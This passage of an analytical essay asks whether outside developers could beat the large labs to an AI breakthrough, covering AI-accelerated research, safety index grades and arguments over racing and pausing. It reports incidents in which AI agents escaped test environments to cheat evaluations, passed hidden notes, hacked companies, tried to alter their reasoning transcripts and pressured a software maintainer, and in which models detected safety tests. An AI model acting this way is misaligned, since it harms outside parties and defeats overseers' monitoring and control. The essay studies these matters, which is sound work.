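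Researchers outside GCHQ later developed equivalent methods without knowing that GCHQ already had them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published an equivalent of Williamson's method in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced an equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis's death.

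GCHQ, a state agency, kept a major discovery secret for 27 years. Its lead lasted only about two to six years, depending on which step you count, because other people came up with the same ideas. GCHQ did very little with that lead because the method was slow on the computers of the time and the agency didn't see how much it would matter.

A secret AI method would probably leave more traces than Cocks's did, and others would probably find it sooner. Cocks needed no laboratory or chips, and his colleagues could check his idea on paper, whereas AI researchers have to train a model to test a new learning algorithm. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1970, while thousands of researchers and dozens of rich companies are looking for better AI today.

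AI is also more worrying than a new code because a government can benefit from it without sharing it. A code isn't much use until many people have it, and eventually somebody studies it. A government could use a much more capable AI in secret for research, hacking or planning, without giving outsiders access. If the method kept improving quickly, a two-year lead might be enough.

### Has anyone found something the large labs lack?

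There is no public evidence that anyone outside the large labs has found a successor to today's models. Pathway may have the cheapest way to solve a moderate share of one set of puzzles, and AMI has a promising way for simulated robots to plan. The result to worry about would be a new design that beats a transformer across many kinds of task at the same compute, with a gap that widens as compute grows. Neither Pathway nor AMI has shown this.

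The large labs are working on the same ideas. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes a design for continual learning that resembles what Core Automation wants. In a normal transformer, attention acts as a short-term memory, and other layers hold long-term knowledge from pre-training. Google's researchers added a range of memories in between, each updating at its own speed, and built a test model called Hope this way. Hope is a proof of concept, so Google hasn't shown that it has solved continual learning either. But if Tworek and Anil publish a better design, Google's researchers, who have been working on the same problem, can run it on far more chips.

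A lack of public results is more reassuring when a group would be likely to announce a breakthrough. Pathway and AMI want attention, customers or both, so we would probably have heard if they had something much better than today's models. Safe Superintelligence has promised no product and publishes nothing, and a secret state programme would do the same, so the lack of public results from them is only very weak evidence that they have found nothing.

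## Does AI-run research favour the large labs?

Human researchers came up with the transformer, diffusion models and the other breakthroughs of the past decade. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so where those breakthroughs came from may be a worse guide to where the next one will come from. The labs with the strongest models and the most chips may start making discoveries faster than anyone else. But AI could also do skilled engineering work that a small group could never afford to hire people for.

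### How much faster is research inside Anthropic?

The best evidence that discovery is moving inside the labs is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

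The main evidence that METR could publish is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

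Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that explanation is right, Anthropic knows things about training that would help its rivals. This may be an early sign of the growing knowledge gap that Buck Shlegeris expected if one company pulled far ahead.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour a doubling of progress would take. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, which Cotra treats as equally important:

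$$R \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

Here $R$ is the rate at which researchers improve their methods, $L$ is their labour and $E$ is their compute for experiments. If $E$ stays the same, raising $R$ two- to threefold requires four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the required increase in labour today is around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

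Under the same formula, a small group with a hundredth of a lab's labour and experimental compute improves its methods at a hundredth of the lab's rate. If AI gave the group as much labour as the lab, its rate would rise to a tenth of the lab's. But AI labour also runs on chips, and the lab can pay for a hundred times as many copies of the AI. The group will therefore stay well below a tenth unless the extra copies are of little use to the lab.

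Epoch AI predicted in April 2026 that labs could widen their lead through AI-run research even if the gap in compute stayed the same. It thought the gains at the time were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. METR's estimate suggests that the gains have since become large.

### What unreleased models discovered in October

The labs' unreleased models have also made discoveries outside AI. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which disproves two standard assumptions in computer science. They concern how fast a computer can tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and how fast it can find the shortest routes between all points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

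The next day OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them with very little human help. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies.

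These were major discoveries, and nobody outside the two companies could use the models that made them. But the discoveries don't make AI noticeably cheaper. In the problem about three numbers, the number of steps used to grow as the square of the list's length. The exponent has now fallen from 2 to 1.9992, and for a list of a billion numbers, that change alone saves less than 2% of the steps.

The results are weaker evidence that the models can find a new way to build AI. Other people had already posed the problems, and a proof can be checked without training anything. The labs also had good reason to publish, because a famous proof is good advertising. If a model found a much better way to train AI, its owner would have good reason to keep it secret, as Anthropic did with the evidence it redacted.

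### What outsiders can do with public models

Far more people can use AI for research than work at the large labs. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) describes how an engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

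The cipher solvers needed only a good model, not the strongest one, and an interest in old letters. Outsiders do well when many neglected problems just need someone to try them, and obscure ideas in AI may be like that. But a solved cipher is much easier to recognise than a better learning method, because the text becomes readable.

Mirendil, a startup whose founders include former Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers, has used AI agents to build a large language model. One researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and worked out why some failed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the project took three and a half months and less than $10 million of compute, including the compute used to run the agents.

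The model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that the researcher and the agents started without an existing pre-training framework, used only public data and did no distillation. In a test of how well models predict code from seven outside projects, Mirendil-Base came second on average, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3. The result is impressive for one person, though predicting code is a narrower skill than delivering working software.

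字母榜 still doubts that Mirendil has lowered the barrier much, which is fair because most small groups don't have $10 million. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would cost about the same at today's prices, so the main saving was in people. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports Mirendil's view that a lack of compute, data and judgement will now hold researchers back more than a shortage of experts. Needing fewer experts greatly helps a group that has money but no experienced engineers, and is less help to a university group that has good ideas but no chips.

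Mirendil plans to sell this ability. Its platform, Lor, can coordinate hundreds of agents for days at a time and works with other developers' models. The company wants small teams in fields such as robotics and materials science to build their own AI with it. This could spread the practical experience that Ben Cottier found important in his study of GPT-3. But Google has invested in Mirendil and supplies some of its chips, so Mirendil's customers wouldn't be entirely independent of the large labs.

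### How far ahead are the internal models?

As expert labour becomes cheaper, it matters more who has the best AI models to do it. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese account of METR's assessment, lists an unreleased model that Anthropic finished training in September or October. It scored 178.6 on the company's index, while the public Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. That 4.1-point gap is about twice the one between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, another public model. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November may have narrowed the gap between the unreleased model and the best public one.

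Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration in AI progress is clear only when the labs' internal models are included. Someone who looks only at public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. The figure is loose, but it means a lab would have an advantage even if it released every model immediately.

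Outsiders also find out about progress late. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

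When progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a group further behind. If the frontier moves twice as fast as it used to, a group that relies on open-weight models three to nine months behind lacks progress that would once have taken six to eighteen months. For the same reason, a lab's small internal lead can matter more than its length suggests, especially if the lab uses the time to build something even better.

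The labs can also widen the gap on purpose. Dina (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that the big labs automate AI research in-house, while their terms of service bar outsiders from using the labs' models to do the same. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who uses a model for ordinary programming, and they don't apply to other developers' open-weight models. A lab has much more control over a model it doesn't release.

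In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. The pause makes it harder for reckless outsiders to use Anthropic's next model, but it also leaves careful outsiders with older tools while the company's own researchers may have better ones. Anthropic will limit that advantage slightly by waiting 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed its next pre-training run.

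The pause won't hold outsiders back much while they can rent strong models from OpenAI and Google. If all the leading labs stopped releasing their best models, outsiders would have to rely on open-weight models, whose developers would no longer have new frontier models to distil from. The gap would then probably grow well beyond a few months.

### Many experiments or one good idea?

How much these advantages matter depends on what it takes to find a new paradigm. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic's model Claude is already very good at this kind of work. In one regular test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos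 Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Large labs will probably dominate progress of this kind, because they can run more agents and more experiments. Outsiders came up with perhaps half of the important methods of the past decade, but their share of future improvements to language models is likely to be smaller.

Some experiments are cheap enough for many startups, though. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, a common problem for anyone who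 can test ideas only at small scale.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals. In November, METR asked public models to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, the models' skills at AI research are improving fast, according to the original study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

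If the next paradigm depends on one good idea that today's researchers dismiss, people outside the labs still have a fair chance of finding it. They may even have a better chance than before, because someone with an unusual idea no longer needs to persuade a team of engineers to build it.

That advantage may not last. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, then compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, since Anthropic picked cases where they had made mistakes, but the models are improving at this kind of judgement too.

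### Are language models still only tools?

If Steven Byrnes is right that language models will remain research tools, a person will still have to supply the crucial idea, so it will matter less who has the best model.

The mathematical results of July 2026 already made his prediction look doubtful, and the October results are even harder to reconcile with it. Language models make discoveries in any ordinary sense of the word, at least in mathematics.

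Byrnes's narrower claim, that models can't keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years, is still open. The mathematics problems came with a clear goal, and METR's tests suggest that models do much worse without one. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

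Language models could speed up Byrnes's scenario even if they serve only as tools. He guessed that a new paradigm would need at most 30 person-years of work to get from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. With the tenfold speed-up that Cotra estimates for Anthropic, one person could do this work in three years. An outsider with weaker models and less compute would probably need longer, and a large lab that learned of the idea would have at least as much help from AI.

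The large labs may not need to learn of a breakthrough from outsiders, because they may make it first. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This forecast is very uncertain, but even a much slower acceleration would leave outsiders little time to make the breakthrough before the labs do.

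## Are outside developers less careful than the safety-focused labs?

An outside developer's breakthrough is more dangerous than a safety-focused lab's only if the outsider is less careful with it. The public record suggests that most outsiders are less careful, but much of that record shows only that they publish less. The safety-focused labs also had serious accidents in 2026.

### What can people outside a company check?

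Anyone can look up whether a developer has a safety framework, whether it published test results when it released a model, and whether independent evaluators have tested that model. Some companies report their accidents. Research papers and job titles give a rough idea of how many people work on safety.

A company can test a model thoroughly and keep the results private, or publish a good safety framework and ignore it when a rival gets ahead. People outside the company can rarely tell how well it protects its weights, which safeguards its own staff switch off, or whether its chief executive would really stop a profitable project.

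Published test results can also mislead, because some models recognise when they are being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on one measure of this awareness, the highest of any model tested, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. So good results from a careful company also need some caution.

### The AI Safety Index

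The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Its experts then graded each company against a fixed standard in six areas, four of which appear in the table. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with F counted as 0, C as 2 and A as 4.

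| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D | F | F |
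| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Meta, the highest-scoring outside developer, is 0.69 points behind Google DeepMind, which is 0.65 points behind Anthropic. The gap between the safety-focused labs and the best outsider is therefore about as large as the spread among those labs.

The low grades have different causes. The reviewers had plenty of evidence against xAI, including reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, and they found no sign of a meaningful safety team. They had little evidence on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, though some gave weight to the lack of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

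The institute mostly chose companies whose models ranked highly on a public leaderboard in April, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. This left out Moonshot, which now makes the best open-weight model, and ByteDance, MiniMax, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It also left out universities, government programmes and startups without a public model, and a small group working in secret would not appear in such an index.

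Some companies may also object to the index itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral came last, so it has an obvious reason to object, but its objection has some merit. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer that thinks fears about superintelligence are exaggerated will lose marks for saying so, however well it tests its products.

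### Other comparisons

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. They examined companies' promises more closely, but they left out developers without a framework and didn't test whether companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to prepare its own material on frameworks, so agreement between the two would be weak confirmation.

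Two newer projects test the models instead. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. An outsider who builds on an open-weight model would therefore start with a less well-behaved system. But a careful developer can still produce a badly behaved model if it lacks skill or money.

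### Who has published a framework?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published framework, nine of them outside developers. The table adds one Chinese laboratory and some developers that have made only general commitments or statements.

| Type of developer | Published a framework | Stated an intention only |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outside China | Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Naver, G42 | Mistral |
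| Startups | Magic, Cohere | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines |
| Chinese developers | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek |

METR's list dates from before Anthropic's current framework, so some developers may have published one since.

Having a safety framework is only weak evidence that a developer is careful. xAI has one, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the framework doesn't specify who decides what to do when a model crosses them.

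### Chinese developers

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. Many of the 857 are probably variants of the same few models, which would make the companies' record look worse than it is. Without the same count for American companies, we also can't tell how much of this lack of published results is specific to Chinese companies.

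Chinese companies may also test models without telling the public. Chinese law requires security assessments before some products launch, and a company that breaks the rules can face large fines or lose its licence. But the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to focus on frontier risks. A Chinese company could therefore pass all the government's tests and still know little about whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

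In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) also find that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter, and suggest that a chip shortage may leave them less compute for testing.

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published evaluations of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It found that most of them lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, according to ChinAI, so the other two presumably did worse. The institute reported most of its results without naming the models, so the public can't tell which developer was more careful.

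Open weights at least let foreign evaluators test Chinese models without the developer's permission. The US government's CAISI, for example, has assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These evaluations normally come after release, when people may already have downloaded the model.

The best-documented Chinese framework comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks in July 2025, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Several Chinese companies had committed in Seoul in 2024 to publish their own frameworks, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in October 2025 that none had done so. Compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

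There has been some progress since. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving such a reason. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems can protect people while the model runs on Z.ai's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and an effort to curb cyber offence by Moonshot's Kimi.

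### The new startups

Magic and Cohere have written safety frameworks, though neither is among the largest AI companies. None of the startups looking for a successor to today's models is on METR's list of companies with such frameworks, but several of them were founded after the list was made.

The chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, one of the outside developers, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. People from Thinking Machines and senior staff at the three safety-focused labs also signed, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 467*. The signatories ask for tools that would let everyone slow down together, but they don't promise to test their own models or to stop at any particular point.

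A startup with no powerful model has little to test, so lacking a safety framework doesn't necessarily make it careless. But a framework is most useful if it exists before a breakthrough, because a group that has just made one, with investors waiting, is in a bad position to start deciding who may stop the project.

### Academic groups

The ethics review that universities have long used wasn't designed to catch dangerous AI research. Review boards in the United States mainly protect people who take part in research. A researcher who trains a new kind of network on public data usually has no human subjects, so the board has nothing to review. Even when a board does review a project, under federal rules it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

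AI conferences can send a paper to ethics reviewers, but by then the authors have already done the experiment and may have posted the paper online. Stanford requires some applicants for AI research grants to describe the risks to society before they get the money. Reviewing research at that stage is better suited to catching a dangerous breakthrough, though it depends on the applicants foreseeing what they will find.

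Individual academics can still be careful. Clark describes a prototype computer worm from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and two other organisations, who didn't name the language model it uses and removed parts of its design from the public paper. The worm runs an open-weight model on the machines it takes over and uses it to plan its next attack. It found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in, for an overall success rate of about 37%.

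The safety-focused labs knew from the start that they were building something dangerous. But an outside developer testing a new learning algorithm might think of it as a minor improvement and publish all the code.

### The labs' own accidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that the attackers were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. They had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand, and were later found to have broken into a second company. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from supposedly secure internal environments. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during its tests. In September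 OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic ran its models without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. Companies have a reasonable motive for switching off some safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But that doesn't explain why the agents could reach real companies, or why nobody was watching closely enough to stop them.

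The problem may extend to the models that labs use internally. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that these models often run without key safeguards and "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing was complete only after a period of broad use by its own staff. If a breakthrough is most dangerous before anyone outside the lab knows about it, this is a serious weakness in the safety-focused labs.

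The UK's AI Security Institute also had an accident during a test in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute was running the test, with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, so this accident is weaker evidence about Anthropic's internal practice than the others are. But it shows that a safety-focused lab had built a model that would do this, and that expert evaluators hadn't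 contained it.

### Why careful developers can look worse

We know about most of these accidents because somebody noticed them, investigated and published the results. The number of accidents on the public record is roughly

$$\text{accidents} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share published}$$

Suppose a careful lab has ten accidents, notices eight and publishes all eight, while a careless lab has twenty, notices four and publishes one. The careful lab then looks eight times as bad in the published record, although it had half as many accidents.

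OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for what they published, but this argument shouldn't excuse them completely. The victim of the Hugging Face attack was the first to make it public, and OpenAI might have found it hard to keep quiet afterwards. Other developers may also have had fewer accidents because their models were less able to cause them. Kimi K3, for instance, did much worse than the best American models on hacking tests. If that is the reason, we can learn little from a clean record about how those developers would behave with a more capable system.

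### Would an outsider's AI be easier to control?

Some outside developers, including Safe Superintelligence, say that safety is their main purpose. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Yann LeCun argues that engineers could build limits directly into the goals of a system that plans with a world model. If any of them is right, an outside breakthrough could replace language models with safer AI.

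Good intentions are weak evidence, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic also began with safety as a stated purpose. A new design could just as easily be harder to control. Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to replace language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that such an AI would be more likely than a language model to pursue its goals ruthlessly, because it would learn mainly from rewards instead of by imitating people.

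Developers would also lose some of their current tools. They can now read a reasoning model's intermediate steps for signs of a bad plan, though this method is imperfect. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague, says the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter their own reasoning transcripts. Pathway's puzzle solver works through a problem without writing any words, so there would be no transcript to read. A large safety team might eventually find another way to look inside such a system, but a group of ten would have trouble sparing anyone to try.

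Small groups may not realise they have a problem. OpenAI's agents exchanged notes for months inside a company with many safety researchers, and Chan says the AI tools that investigators used to review the records were "super, super unreliable". A small group has fewer agents to watch, and its members may all know exactly what is running, but they would have no earlier accidents to learn from. Like the inventors of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, they might also be wrong about why their own system works.

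### How large is the difference?

The three safety-focused labs average 2.3 on the AI Safety Index, and the other six companies average 0.8. The unrounded averages differ by about 1.6 points, or a grade and a half.

The gap between outside developers and the safety-focused labs varies by area. Converted back to points, the letter grades show a gap of about 2.0 in risk assessment, which depends heavily on what companies publish about their tests, and 1.4 in current harms, which relies more on how models perform and what they have done. Z.ai and Alibaba got an F for risk assessment, against C+ for each of the three labs, but their C− for current harms is only one step below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's C. Most of the measured difference for these two companies could therefore come from missing evidence, though this is clearly not the case for xAI.

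A developer that hasn't published a framework has made no detailed public promise that anyone can hold it to, whatever it does in private. Missing test results are harder to interpret, since the developer may have done excellent tests or none at all. The reviewers often couldn't tell which, because only two of the six outsiders, Meta and Z.ai, answered the institute's survey.

External auditors could settle part of this question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This requirement may not cover small groups, which are also exempt from laws that apply only above a certain size.

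The average large outside company is probably less careful than the three labs, though the Index may overstate the gap. If a university published a powerful method, the least careful adopter would matter more than the average one. Nobody has measured how careful small, unknown groups are, and the care taken by such a group would depend on who was in it.

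## What follows for racing, pausing and regulation?

Some labs say they are building powerful AI partly because they worry about careless rivals. People also use this worry to argue against a pause. It also creates a problem for any law that identifies dangerous developers by their size.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic describes building AI as a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Amodei (2026) applies the same reasoning to governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

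This could mean that a careful lab should try to finish first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that this is what he means by a "Race to the Top". He thinks a careful company that succeeds puts pressure on its rivals to be careful too. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

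That is a plausible account of how labs influence each other when they compete for the same staff, and it should also apply to startups that hire from the frontier labs. But a professor with three students or a secret state programme isn't competing for those recruits, so this influence is weakest on the outsiders who are hardest to watch.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy involves a tradeoff, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company has some influence even if it isn't in the lead, which makes the case for taking part stronger than the case for leading.

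### What is wrong with the argument?

Any developer can justify racing by arguing that a less careful rival might get there first. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI after criticising OpenAI and Google. At most one company can be the most careful, but every company that believes it is the most careful has a reason to race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it warns about, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

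A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Let $q$ be the chance that a careful lab, by taking part, gets to dangerous AI first in place of a less careful developer. Let $a$ be the risk of catastrophe if the careful lab is first and $b$ the risk if the other developer is. If another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds $d$ to the risk, then taking part makes the world safer only if

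$$q(b-a) > d$$

If $b$ is 20%, $a$ is 10% and $q$ is one third, taking part lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points, so it does harm if the extra hurry adds more than that. These numbers are invented, and people can disagree about each term. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If careful development isn't much safer, $b-a$ is small and the argument for taking part fails even when $q$ is large.

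Frontier work also helps the outsiders it is supposed to guard against. Rivals copy the labs' methods, as they did after OpenAI released o1, and some staff leave to start their own companies.

Being first at language models may not help if the danger comes from a different paradigm. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and that the careful lab's lead would not help in that case. In the example above, $q$ falls to one sixth and the benefit falls to 1.7 points. So the more someone worries about an outsider with a new paradigm, the less reason they have to race on the current one.

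A lead in language models would probably still be worth something. A frontier lab has the chips and engineers to copy a new method once it hears of it, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. Paul Christiano has made a similar suggestion, which Steven Byrnes discusses in *Foom & Doom 1*. A dangerous AI would grow by exploiting opportunities such as badly secured chips, profitable trades that nobody has made, and people it can manipulate. Safe AI could use up or close off those opportunities first.

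Byrnes doubts that this would protect anyone from his scenario, because even if five years of moderately capable AI left nothing for another such AI to exploit, a superintelligence would still find plenty. This seems right if the leap is as large as he expects. But an outsider's AI that started near the labs' own level and improved over months would have a much harder time outdoing defenders who had equally good AI and far more chips.

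### Would a pause hand the lead to outsiders?

Many people at the labs would like to be able to slow down but don't want to do it alone. About 1,300 employees, including Amodei, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. According to the text Clark reproduces, there is a real risk that AI research will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier.

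Automated AI research requires strong models and a lot of compute, so tools for pacing it might restrain a rich startup but would do little about ten people with an unusual idea. Clark describes the signatories as coming from the major Western labs, so the statement is not evidence that Chinese developers would agree.

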